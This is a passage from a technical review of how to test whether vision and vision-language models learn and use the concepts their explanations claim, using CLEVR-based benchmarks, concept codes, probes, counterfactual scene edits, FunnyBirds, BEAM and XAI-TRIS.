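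Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, add a test of whether a model's behaviour changes when the visual evidence changes, and argue that no single check is enough. Earlier evidence on whether faithfulness predicts generalisation is mixed. On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues found that the network with the least faithful modules tended to generalise best to new kinds of programs. On DROP, training the modules on their intermediate results raised the score on new kinds of questions from 32.3 to 78.3.

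## Learned concepts compared with CLEVR's known attributes

Designers name a module network's modules in advance, so researchers can check whether the "cube" module finds cubes. Some other models form their own concepts, which have no names, only codes. A researcher then has to work out whether code 3 stands for "purple", for "purple or blue", or for nothing in particular. The researcher can check this against CLEVR's scene graphs, which record each object's color, shape, size and material.

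### Codes without labels

*Neural Concept Binder* presents a method of the same name (NCB) that learns concepts from unlabelled CLEVR images. Its first stage, a network called SysBinder, gives each object its own slot, like the slot attention used for CLEVR-Hans, but also divides each slot into 16 blocks of 128 numbers. Training adjusts the network until a decoder can redraw the image from the blocks. Nobody specifies which block should hold colour, but each block has to build its content from its own small set of learned patterns, which encourages the blocks to specialise.

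The second stage replaces each object's 2,048 numbers with a list of at most 16 codes. For each block, NCB collects the values from many images of single objects and groups them with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Each group gets a code, such as A3 for a group in block A, and NCB stores the group's average and some typical members. For a new object, NCB compares each block with the stored examples for that block and assigns the code of the nearest one.

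### Reading the attributes from the codes

The researchers trained a decision tree for each kind of attribute to see how much the codes reveal about the true attributes. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests on the codes. The table gives the trees' percentage accuracy on new objects, averaged over shape, colour, size and material and three training runs.

| Labelled objects used to train the trees | NCB's codes | SysBinder's original numbers | SysBinder's own discrete codes |
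|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 86.2 |
| 200 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 81.1 |
| 50 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 61.7 |
| 20 | 88.6 | 79.1 | 49.8 |

Guessing would score 36.5 percent, the average of one in three for shape, one in eight for colour, and one in two each for size and material. One version of SysBinder, trained to produce discrete codes from the start, scored exactly this no matter how many labelled objects the trees were given, so it had evidently learned nothing useful.

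Accuracy on colour, the attribute with the most values, may be lower than the average. If the trees made no mistakes on shape, size and material, an average of 97.3 percent would mean a colour accuracy of only 89 percent.

The bottom row is the best test of how well the codes are organised. With 20 labelled objects, a tree has two or three examples of each colour on average, so it can't learn a complicated translation from codes to colours. When the researchers replaced HDBSCAN with k-means, a simpler clustering algorithm, accuracy stayed at 97.3 percent with 2,000 labelled objects but fell from 88.6 to 73.5 percent with 20. High accuracy with many labels therefore shows that the codes contain the attributes, but not that they divide objects up as CLEVR does.

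### Two codes for purple

Some learned codes do not match CLEVR's attribute values. The researchers also trained NCB on CLEVR-Easy, in which every object is large and metallic. One block appeared to encode colour, but it had two codes for purple and one with no clear meaning. A block for shape had a code for each of the three shapes and an ambiguous fourth. On full CLEVR, most blocks had up to 50 codes, and a few had many more. Some of these encoded position, which varies continuously and has no natural groups.

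A decision tree can simply translate both purple codes as "purple". A stricter measure allows each colour only one code:

`matching accuracy = (1/N) × max over π of Σ n(k, π(k))`

*N* is the number of objects, and *n(k, a)* is the number with code *k* and true colour *a*. The assignment π gives each code at most one colour, and no two codes the same colour. The sum runs over all codes that π assigns a colour, and the measure uses the π that gives the largest sum.

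Here is an invented example with 100 objects, 25 of each colour.

| Code | Red | Blue | Purple | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The best assignment matches code 1 with red, 2 with blue, 3 with purple and 5 with grey, and leaves code 4 without a colour. The matching accuracy is (25 + 25 + 13 + 20)/100 = 0.83. If several codes could share a colour, code 4 would also count as purple, and the score would be 0.95. NCB's tree scores are even more lenient, since a tree can combine codes from several blocks.

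NCB lets a user merge two codes by giving their stored examples the same code. Merging codes 3 and 4 would raise the matching accuracy to 0.95, but the five grey objects under code 1 would still have the wrong code. Correcting that would require changing the stored examples or the network.

Researchers use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best assignment because trial and error would take too long with many codes. According to *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm can match whole concepts, such as a block with colour, and recovers the correspondence exactly if each learned concept equals one true concept, except that its values may be relabelled. If a learned concept mixes colour with size, the correspondence can be arbitrarily hard to recover.

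*Neural Concept Binder* also tests the codes on CLEVR-Sudoku, where pictures of CLEVR objects replace the digits, so every "1" might be a yellow sphere. The standard puzzles have 51 cells filled in, and one misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures per digit, NCB's codes solved about 50 percent of the puzzles, compared with about 61 percent for a model trained on attribute labels. A system whose mistakes were independent would have to read almost 99 percent of the pictures correctly to solve half the puzzles.

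Deleting unhelpful codes considerably raised the share of solved puzzles. A decision tree trained on CLEVR's attribute labels chose which codes to delete, simulating the human revision that the researchers credit for the improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a person could find the unhelpful codes by looking at examples.

### Right labels, wrong concepts

Unlike NCB's codes, the concepts in some other models have names from the start. A neuro-symbolic model may combine a fixed rule, such as "the answer is yes if both objects have the same colour", with a neural network that names the colours. If the training data contain only the yes/no answers, the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, where the model gives the right answers but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

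Suppose the network calls every red object "cyan" and every blue object "brown". For a red and a blue cube, the rule compares "cyan" with "brown" and correctly answers no. For two red cubes, it compares "cyan" with "cyan" and correctly answers yes. This works for any relabelling π that gives the eight colours eight different names:

`π(a) = π(b) exactly when a = b`

There are 8! = 40,320 such relabellings, and all of them fit the answers equally well. Only one gives every colour its true name, and 14,833 give every colour a wrong name. A relabelling picked at random would name one colour in eight correctly on average.

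All 40,320 ways of assigning CLEVR's eight colour names to its eight colours have a matching accuracy of 1.0, because the measure applies the best translation before counting mistakes. That is appropriate for NCB, whose codes have no names. For a model that displays the word "cyan", the researcher should compare the names with CLEVR's colours directly. A model with swapped colour names would also fail if given a rule that mentions a particular colour, such as the "large blue sphere" in CLEVR-Hans.

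Incomplete training data allow a worse shortcut, in which several colours share a name. This could happen to a model described in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023), which first learns "same colour" from grey and red objects, then from green and blue ones.

| True colour | Model's name |
|---|---|
| grey | "grey" |
| red | "red" |
| green | "grey" |
| blue | "red" |

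This model answers every training question correctly because no training pair combines colours from the two groups. It would wrongly answer that a grey object and a green object have the same colour. With equal numbers of each colour, its matching accuracy is only 0.5, so here the measure detects the problem. Training data could rule out such mergers in CLEVR only if it included all 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs of different colours, since a model could merge any two colours it never had to distinguish.

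In practice, different training runs reach different solutions. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) trained networks to recognise playing cards from the answers to a calculation in which some cards have the same value. For example, the 3 of clubs (3 × 2) and the 2 of spades (2 × 3) both count as 6. Over five runs, the networks converged to the same accuracy on the answers but very different accuracies on the cards.

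A few labels can determine which name belongs to which concept. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image for each concept. For the relabelled colours, seven labelled objects, each a different colour, would be enough in principle, because only one name would be left for the eighth.

### The CLEVR-based task in rsbench

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduces rsbench, a collection of tasks known to allow reasoning shortcuts. One of them, CLE4EVR, comes from work by Marconato and colleagues. Its scenes are like CLEVR's, and its objects come in ten shapes, ten colours, three sizes and two materials. By default, an image is positive if at least two of its objects have the same shape and colour.

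According to the rsbench paper, if the training images cover all shapes and colours, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another. This claim presumably excludes consistent relabellings, since swapping the names "red" and "blue" everywhere would also leave every label unchanged. If some combinations are missing, a model can confuse shapes and colours even when it processes each object separately. For example, it might take blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa.

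The suite includes a program, countrss, that counts the possible solutions before anyone trains a model. It counts the translations α from true to learned concepts that preserve every training label:

`rule(α(c)) = rule(c) for every combination of concepts c in the training data`

This condition gives the 40,320 relabellings when applied to "same colour" with all pairs present. The count depends heavily on the data. For the task of deciding whether an odd number of three bits are 1, countrss finds 24 solutions if the training data include every combination of bits, and 192 if they include only one combination.

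The suite's experiments with trained models leave out CLE4EVR. The closest task they include is SDD-OIA, whose traffic scenes are rendered by a generator based on CLEVR's code. The model has to decide which of four driving actions are allowed, and the record for each scene lists 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian". A model can confuse these two and still get the actions right, because the car must stop for both.

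The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the actions and the concepts. Concept collapse measures how far a model merges concepts. It is 1 − *p*/*m*, where *p* is the number of distinct concept combinations the model predicts and *m* is the number that occur in either its predictions or the true records. The model that uses two names for four colours would score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, while a pure relabelling would score 0. The last column gives results on actions under new rules that let an ambulance cross a red light in an emergency.

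| Model | Actions | Concepts | Collapse | Actions under new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (supplied rules) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (supplied rules) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model (some concept labels) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Classifier on CLIP, a pretrained image-text model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

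The model with the best concepts was the worst at predicting actions, while the ordinary network predicted actions best despite having some of the worst concepts. The two models given the correct rules did little better on concepts, so having those rules didn't make their concepts correct.

The scores for the last two models are less certain because these models don't output concepts. The researchers instead trained linear classifiers to detect concepts in the models' internal activations. The paper warns that this method can miss concepts that aren't linearly separable. That may be why the CLIP-based model has the lowest concept score but performs best on the new rules.

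### Decoding a concept, matching it and using it

An attribute is decodable if a classifier can predict it from a model's activations. A stronger finding is that a single unit or code represents the attribute, as when a table matching units or codes to attributes has one large number in each row and column. CLEVR's annotations are enough to check both claims, because each check compares the model's activations with the true attributes. Even if both claims hold, the model may not use the attribute to reach its answer.

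The researchers trained a classifier on NCB's codes, using a simplified version of CLEVR-Hans with one object per image. They used Integrated Gradients to find the codes that mattered for each class, and interpreted those codes by looking at example objects.

| Class | Meaning of the important codes | Missing from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| large grey cube | large; four codes for grey, one of which also covers red | cube |
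| small metal cube | cube; four codes for small | metal |
| large blue sphere | sphere; four codes for blue, two of which also cover other properties | large |

The decision trees could predict shape, size and material from NCB's codes, so the missing attributes were probably available, but the classifier apparently didn't have to use them. Among these three classes, every small object is a metal cube, so "metal" adds nothing to "small". Comparing the codes with CLEVR's attributes can't show whether the classifier uses an attribute, because the codes are the same either way.

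The evidence for what the classifier used comes from Integrated Gradients, an explanation method that might itself be wrong. Changing the data gives more direct evidence. In another experiment, the training images included CLEVR-Hans's planted grey cue, but the test images didn't. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2 percent on validation images to 79.3 percent on test images, so it must have relied on grey.

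The researchers then set the codes for grey to zero and retrained the classifier, which raised test accuracy more than correcting its explanations did. This shows that a classifier can do better without grey. Measuring how much the original classifier depended on grey would require zeroing the codes without retraining.

In NCB, the researchers also replaced an object's shape block with one from an object of another shape, and the decoder redrew the object with the new shape. A block from an object of the same shape left the redrawn object unchanged. The decoder therefore uses this block for shape, but the classifier is a separate network and may not use it the same way.

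### Probes and interventions in larger models

The same distinctions apply to large pretrained models, which are usually studied with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. Probes often work well when an image contains one object. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used generated drawings of faces to test DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. For a single face, linear probes recovered all nine geometric properties with correlations of at least 0.98. The probes did much worse on drawings of two faces whose positions and attributes varied independently.

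The difficulty is binding, which means keeping each attribute with its own object. A model might represent red, blue, cube and sphere without representing that the cube is red. CLEVR is suited to studying this problem because its scenes contain several objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that linear probes are insufficient for testing binding and uses non-linear ones. A more powerful probe can detect more information, but it may also compute the combination of attributes itself from simpler information in the activations.

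Control images can show what a probe depends on. *I Walk the Line* (2026) trained probes to detect which parts of an image belong to the same object. The images contained two identical random blobs, so colour, shape and texture couldn't help. In the controls, the researchers rotated the small patches that make up the image, or shuffled the patches of each object. The probes generally did better on the intact images, which suggests that the models' activations reflect an object's unbroken outline as well as the similarity and closeness of its parts.

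Two studies use CLEVR scenes themselves. One, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), rendered 5,000 new scenes for each number of objects and captioned each one. The researchers split the data by combinations of attribute and object, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising combinations from its training data. They concluded that CLIP loses track of which attribute belongs to which object when it compares an image with a text, but not within images or texts alone. A probe may therefore find information in the image that plays no part in the image-text comparisons people use CLIP for.

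*What do your logits know?* (2026) looks for CLEVR attributes in the final scores a model uses to choose its next word. It trains probes for properties of the object in question, the background and added noise, and separates attributes mentioned in the prompt from those that aren't. If a probe can decode an attribute that is irrelevant to the answer, decoding alone is poor evidence that the model uses it, even this close to the output.

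Activation interventions directly test whether a model uses the information in its activations. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines probes with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, two images might differ only in the colour of the cube to the right of the yellow sphere, which is cyan in one and red in the other. The researcher runs the model on both images, replaces some activations in the cyan run with those from the red run, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from "cyan" to "red", the copied activations carried information that the model used. The study measures the average probability that the model assigns to the answer the copied activations should produce, and includes only examples that the model originally answered correctly.

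Replacing a whole layer's activations doesn't identify a single unit for "red". Sparse autoencoders may help, because they rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to *SAVERA* (2026), Pach and colleagues showed that changing such features in the image-processing part of a vision-language model can affect its output.

Sparse autoencoders don't yet seem to have been fully tested this way on CLEVR scenes. A researcher could first tabulate how well each feature matches each true attribute, then switch off the feature that best matches "red". If the model uses that feature only for colour, its answers about the colour of red objects should change, but its answers about their shape should stay the same.

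## Editing the scene or fixing the model's rule: checks that CLEVR's annotations alone cannot give

CLEVR's annotations record only the labelling rule. Instead of changing a model's activations, a researcher can get evidence about the learned rule by changing the scene and leaving the model alone, or by building a model by hand so that its rule is known.

### Rendering the scene again

CLEVR's scenes are easy to edit because the generator renders each image from a record of the objects. A researcher can copy the record, change the copy by deleting, moving or recolouring one object, and render it in Blender. The camera and lights, which the generator normally shifts at random, should stay where they were, so that the new image shows the same scene with one thing changed. This is called a counterfactual image. Running the question's program on the edited record gives the correct answer for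 the new image.

Photographs are much harder to edit than CLEVR scenes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erased cars from driving scenes and had to discard cases in which the red glare of the taillights remained. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) could only remove parts of a photograph, because image generators were limited at the time. When Blender renders a CLEVR scene without an object, the object's shadow and its reflections in nearby metal objects disappear too.

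Recolouring is especially useful because, unlike a heatmap, it can separate the effect of the large grey cube's colour in CLEVR-Hans from the effect of its shape. If a researcher re-renders a class 1 scene with a red cube and the network no longer chooses class 1, its original answer depended on the colour. An edit shows this dependence for a single image, whereas CLEVR-Hans's test images show it on average across different scenes.

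An edited image can also serve as an explanation. *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA* (2019) proposes showing users an image for which the model would give a different answer to the same question. The edit has to suit the question. Changing the colour of a skateboard's wheel is informative if the question is about the wheel's colour, but irrelevant if it is about the board.

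### Moving objects without changing the answer

*Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) turned scene edits into a game. An adversary network moves the objects in a CLEVR scene, and a trained model answers the original question about the new image. The adversary earns 1 point for turning a right answer into a wrong one and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 if the new scene is invalid.

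A rearranged scene is invalid if the question's program gives a different answer than it did for the original scene, or if an object lies outside CLEVR's usual boundaries. Without the boundary rule, the adversary would spread the objects so far apart that they look tiny. The adversary can choose among up to 49¹⁰ arrangements, and it needs only the model's answers, not its internal calculations.

The tested models included TbD-net and MDETR, a transformer that answers 99.7 percent of CLEVR's questions correctly. Mouselinos and colleagues conclude that the adversary can easily fool models that seem to match human performance. High accuracy on CLEVR's own scenes therefore overstates how reliably these models follow the program. But the adversary searches for failures, so its success doesn't show how often a model would fail on ordinary scenes. It also moves many objects at once, which makes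 it hard to tell which move caused the mistake.

This game couldn't detect the rightmost-cube network from the earlier sections. The table shows how edits to the invented five-object scene affect the question "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?"

| Edit | Correct answer | Rightmost-cube network |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the cyan cube purple | purple | purple |
| Remove the green sphere | cyan | cyan |
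| Remove the red cube | cyan | cyan |
| Move the yellow sphere to the far left | none, because two cubes qualify | cyan |
| Remove the yellow sphere | none, because there is no such sphere | cyan |

Only the last two edits could reveal that the network ignores the sphere, and both make the question ill-posed. We can still compare the network's answer probabilities before and after. If they hardly change when the sphere disappears, the network almost certainly wasn't using it. A large change would be weaker evidence that the network was using the sphere, because the training questions always had an answer and the network may behave unpredictably on a question without one.

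*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* has the same problem with photographs. One of its questions asks what a woman is pushing, and the edit removes the stroller. The study included a separate control with a null option, presumably so that the model could reject all the other answers.

### What an edit can confuse

Edits often change more than one thing. In the invented scene, the large yellow cylinder stands in front of the cyan cube and slightly to its left, so it may hide part of the cube. If removing the cylinder changes the model's answer, the model may have used the cylinder, or the answer may have changed because more of the cube is now visible. CLEVR-XAI's second rendering gives each object its own flat colour, so a researcher can compare the visible pixels of the remaining objects before and after each edit and keep only the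 edits that leave them unchanged.

Removing one object at a time can also miss objects that matter only in combination. The invented scene has two cubes, so the answer to "Are there any cubes?" stays "yes" when only one is removed. A researcher who tested only single removals would conclude that neither cube mattered. Testing every combination of ten objects would require 1,024 images, including the original.

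An unchanged answer is informative only if the edit should have changed it. CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, includes questions about what would happen if a certain object were removed. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) found that in about 47 percent of these questions, the object never hits anything, so removing it makes no difference. About 45 percent of the remaining questions can be answered as if they were about the original video. A model therefore has to work out a different course of events for roughly 29 percent of all the removal questions.

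Finally, an edited scene may be unlike the training data. CLEVR's scenes have at least three objects, so removing one from the smallest scenes leaves fewer objects than in any training image. Recolouring is safe for models trained on ordinary CLEVR, where any shape can have any colour, but not for models trained on Condition A of CLEVR-CoGenT, which has no gray cylinders. If such a model fails on a gray cylinder, it may have relied on the old colour or may be unable to handle the new combination. But *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) shows a model that found a gray cylinder even though its training data had none.

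### FunnyBirds: removal as part of the training

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset designed so that removing a bird's part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. Each of its 50 invented species combines a neutral body with one of 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. The researchers picked the species at random from the 2,592 possible combinations. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints.

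FunnyBirds removes a random number of parts from each bird in half of its training set. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so training treats every species with the remaining parts as equally correct. CLEVR has no equivalent for questions about an object that has been removed.

The most direct test of faithfulness is the single deletion score. The researchers remove one part at a time and measure how far the network's score for the species falls. They then check whether the explanation ranks the parts in the same order:

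`single deletion score = 1/2 + ρ/2`

ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The following example is invented.

| Part | Relevance in the heatmap | Fall in score when removed | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.35 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Wings | 0.25 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Tail | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0 |
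| Feet | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8 and the single deletion score is 0.9. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

Hesse and colleagues also ran a check that resembles CLEVR-XAI's because it uses only the rule of the data. It compares the parts that the explanation marks as important with sets of parts that are enough to identify the species. There can be several such sets, and only the best match counts. The table compares the two checks.

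| Network | Explanation | Match with a sufficient set of parts | Single deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.70 |
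| BagNet | its own heatmap | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| ProtoPNet | its own prototypes | 0.93 | 0.24 |

ProtoPNet explains its answers by pointing to patches of training images that supposedly look like parts of the new image. These explanations match the labelling rule almost perfectly, but they do worse than chance at ranking the parts by how much the network loses when each is removed. Some of this contrast arises because the check against the rule doesn't penalise an explanation for marking too many parts. Still, the table is good evidence that an explanation can agree with the labelling rule and describe the network poorly.

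The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. Grad-CAM, which came last on CLEVR-XAI, beats Integrated Gradients on two of the three networks here. BagNet had the best overall score. It combines evidence from small patches of the image in a simple way, so its heatmap is close to its actual calculation. Its score was still only 0.76, which suggests that the metric has limits, since a patch of 33 × 33 pixels can cover more than one part.

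Hesse and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that ranking the parts by single removals assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. A real network may not work that way. Like the two cubes, a beak and a tail may each be enough to identify a species, in which case removing only one has little effect.

FunnyBirds also tests whether the background matters by removing background objects one at a time and counting how often the species' score falls by less than 5 percent. The drop was that small at least 98 percent of the time for all but one of the networks. CLEVR-XAI assumes that the ground is irrelevant but doesn't test the assumption in this way.

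Hesse and colleagues also tested explanations that swap regions between images. They used the method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which finds regions of a second image that would push the network towards that image's class if they replaced regions of the first. The test used pairs of birds that differed in about four parts. When the viewpoints matched, an average of 2.75 swaps per pair didn't involve the same part in both images, for example putting a neck where an eye should be. Hesse and colleagues consider such swaps meaningless to people, but the swaps may still be faithful to the network because they were chosen for their effect on it.

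FunnyBirds is limited to networks trained on cartoon-like birds with missing parts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth apply the same idea to natural images in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They train a network on images with one patch deleted, then compare the heatmap's ranking of the patches with the effect of deleting each one. The images are more realistic, but the experimenter no longer controls what each patch contains.

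### BEAM: a classifier with a rule set by hand

Editing a scene shows how a trained network responds, but it doesn't reveal the network's whole rule. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at ICPR in August 2026, avoids this problem by constructing its own networks. It includes convolutional and transformer classifiers, each with explanations derived from its own calculations.

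An earlier version shows how to build the convolutional kind. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set every weight by hand. The first layer detects small patterns of 3 × 3 pixels. Later layers combine the detections with simple logic, where 1 means that a pattern is present and 0 that it is absent:

- `A and B = max(0, A + B − 1)`
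- `A or B = min(1, A + B)`
- `not A = 1 − A`

Each of these is an ordinary network unit with an output between 0 and 1. Four patterns form a concept, and an image is a 3 × 3 arrangement of concepts. An image's class depends on where a concept occurs. In one class it occurs in both the second and third positions, in another it occurs in exactly one of those two, and in another it occurs in none of the first four.

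To obtain the correct explanation, the researchers work backwards from the class score. An "and" passes its full influence to each input, while an "or" divides it among the active inputs. The network's rule is certain, but the contributions are exact only under this convention. Suppose the rule is "(A and B) or C" and all three are present. The convention gives A, B and C an influence of 0.5 each. Another reasonable convention would also divide the influence at "and", giving A and B 0.25 each and C 0.5.

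BEAM reports four findings, and the 2023 study helps to explain them.

Explanations differ in quality between pixels that count for a class (positive relevance) and pixels that count against it (negative relevance). In the 2023 study, about 70 percent of the positive relevance from Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad was correct, by a measure similar to precision, compared with 44 and 47 percent of the negative relevance.

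The second finding is that methods highlight all instances of a concept even when only some contribute to the output. In the 2023 study, Grad-CAM did this because it draws on a layer that comes before the network discards instances in the wrong positions. This matters for CLEVR because a heatmap that highlights both cubes in the invented scene could mean that the network compared them, or just that the method highlights cubes. We can't easily tell which with a trained network, but we can be certain with a hand-built one.

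The third finding is that methods explain non-linear relationships incorrectly. When a class is defined by a concept appearing in exactly one of two positions, Brandt and colleagues argue that the heatmap should include both positions, because the class also depends on the empty one. Only three of the 14 methods in the 2023 study included both, even partially.

The fourth is that methods fail to show when an image belongs to a class because something is absent. CLEVR's existence questions with the answer "no" also depend on absence, and CLEVR-XAI's evaluation leaves them out. The hand-built networks suggest that the difficulty lies with the methods as well as the masks.

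The 2023 study also applied CLEVR-XAI's two scores to its networks.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Grad-CAM also does badly when the model's rule is known for certain, so its poor result on CLEVR-XAI was not just due to uncertainty about what the model had learned. Integrated Gradients has an advantage on these images because its black baseline represents the absence of a pattern. Brandt and colleagues note that this baseline suits classes that require a concept to be present, but not those that require one to be absent.

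As they acknowledge, their networks are less realistic than trained ones. Each pattern and logical step has its own unit, whereas a trained network may spread a concept over many units and mix it with others. A method that fails on such a simple network has a real flaw, although the flaw may matter less on some trained networks. Even if a method works on the simple network, it may still fail on a trained one.

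*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) trains models so that one feature should matter more to one model than to another, without claiming to know the exact contributions. A CLEVR version could train one network on CLEVR-Hans's confounded images and another on images with cubes of all colours. If results on the test images confirm that the first network learned the colour cue, "grey" should receive more relevance in that network than in the second.

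### XAI-TRIS: when an unrelated pixel helps

A network may also use pixels that carry no information about the class. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) studied this in trained networks of three architectures. Each image contains a tetromino, a four-square shape from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. The benchmark has one linear task and three non-linear ones, and in each the researchers control which pixels carry information about the class.

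Popular explanation methods often did no better than random heatmaps or simple edge filters, which highlight outlines without using the network. The explanation methods assigned importance to pixels with no statistical relationship to the class, which Clark and colleagues count as false positives. Explanations also varied greatly between architectures.

Some of these pixels are suppressor variables, features that are unrelated to the class but help the model remove noise from other features. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, smoothing the noise creates such pixels because it makes background pixels share noise with neighbouring pixels on the shape. A simplified example has one pixel on the shape and one beside it.

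| Class | Signal | Noise | Shape pixel | Background pixel | Shape minus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The background pixel is 0 or 1 equally often in both classes, so it can't predict the class on its own. A shape pixel of 1 can occur in either class. Subtracting the background pixel from the shape pixel always gives the class, so a well-trained network should learn to do this.

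The gradient of this rule is +1 for the shape pixel and −1 for the background pixel. A heatmap that ignores the signs would give both pixels equal relevance and have a mass accuracy of 0.5 on the shape. Clark and colleagues would count the background relevance as a false positive. But changing the background pixel would change the network's output, so the heatmap is faithful.

Both views are reasonable for different purposes. A highlighted suppressor could mislead doctors who want to know where a disease shows in a scan, but someone who wants to know how the network works needs to see it. For the second purpose, XAI-TRIS's false positives include both relevance that a method assigns wrongly and relevance that it assigns correctly. The benchmark's version with uncorrelated noise helps to separate the two. Its background contains no information about the noise on the shape, so a network should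 gain nothing by using it.

### Could a suppressor arise in CLEVR?

Lighting is a plausible suppressor in CLEVR, and Clark and colleagues give background lighting as an example of one. CLEVR's ground is the same in every scene, but the generator shifts the lights slightly, so the ground's brightness in the image can vary. This brightness is unrelated to any object's colour, but it could help a network interpret that colour.

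Suppose a surface has a brightness of 0.6 (the numbers here are exaggerated). If the ground beside it has a brightness of 0.3, the light is dim and the surface is probably yellow. If the ground also has a brightness of 0.6, the light is strong and the surface may be brown. Comparing the two values would therefore help a network identify the colour. Scoring with CLEVR-XAI's masks would still treat any relevance on the ground as misplaced, even though the case for the masks is strongest for questions about colour.

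The effect is probably small, because CLEVR's lights move only slightly and its colours differ in hue as well as brightness, so a network can usually recognise a colour without using the ground. The low relevance that Integrated Gradients gave the ground on CLEVR-XAI isn't conclusive evidence, because the method's grey baseline nearly matched the ground's colour.

A scene edit could test more directly whether the network uses the ground. The researcher would render the scene again with the ground slightly lighter or darker, within the range that CLEVR's own lights produce. This would also change the light that the ground reflects onto the objects, so the researcher would then put the original object pixels back into the new image. If the network's answers or probabilities changed, it was using the ground.

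### What each design fixes

The designs differ in what the researcher controls and what remains uncertain.

| Design | Data | Labelling rule | Learned rule | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI's masks | fixed, with a full record of each scene | fixed by the question's program | unknown, though accuracy rules out some candidates | trained network, rendered scenes |
| CLEVR-Hans's planted confounders | fixed | fixed, with a known false cue beside it | partly known, because the test images show whether the cue matters | trained networks, rendered scenes |
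| CLEVR scene edits, as in Mouselinos and colleagues | fixed before and after the edit | fixed, if the question stays well-posed | measured for each edit, but not known as a whole | trained networks, rendered scenes |
| FunnyBirds (Hesse and colleagues) | fixed, with removable parts | fixed, with several sufficient sets of parts | measured for each removed part | trained networks that have seen missing parts, cartoon-like birds |
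| XAI-TRIS (Clark and colleagues) | fixed, including the noise | fixed by the informative pixels | unknown, and may include suppressors | trained networks, simple shapes on noise |
| BEAM (Brandt and colleagues) | fixed | fixed | fixed by hand, with contributions that depend on a convention | hand-built networks, artificial patterns |
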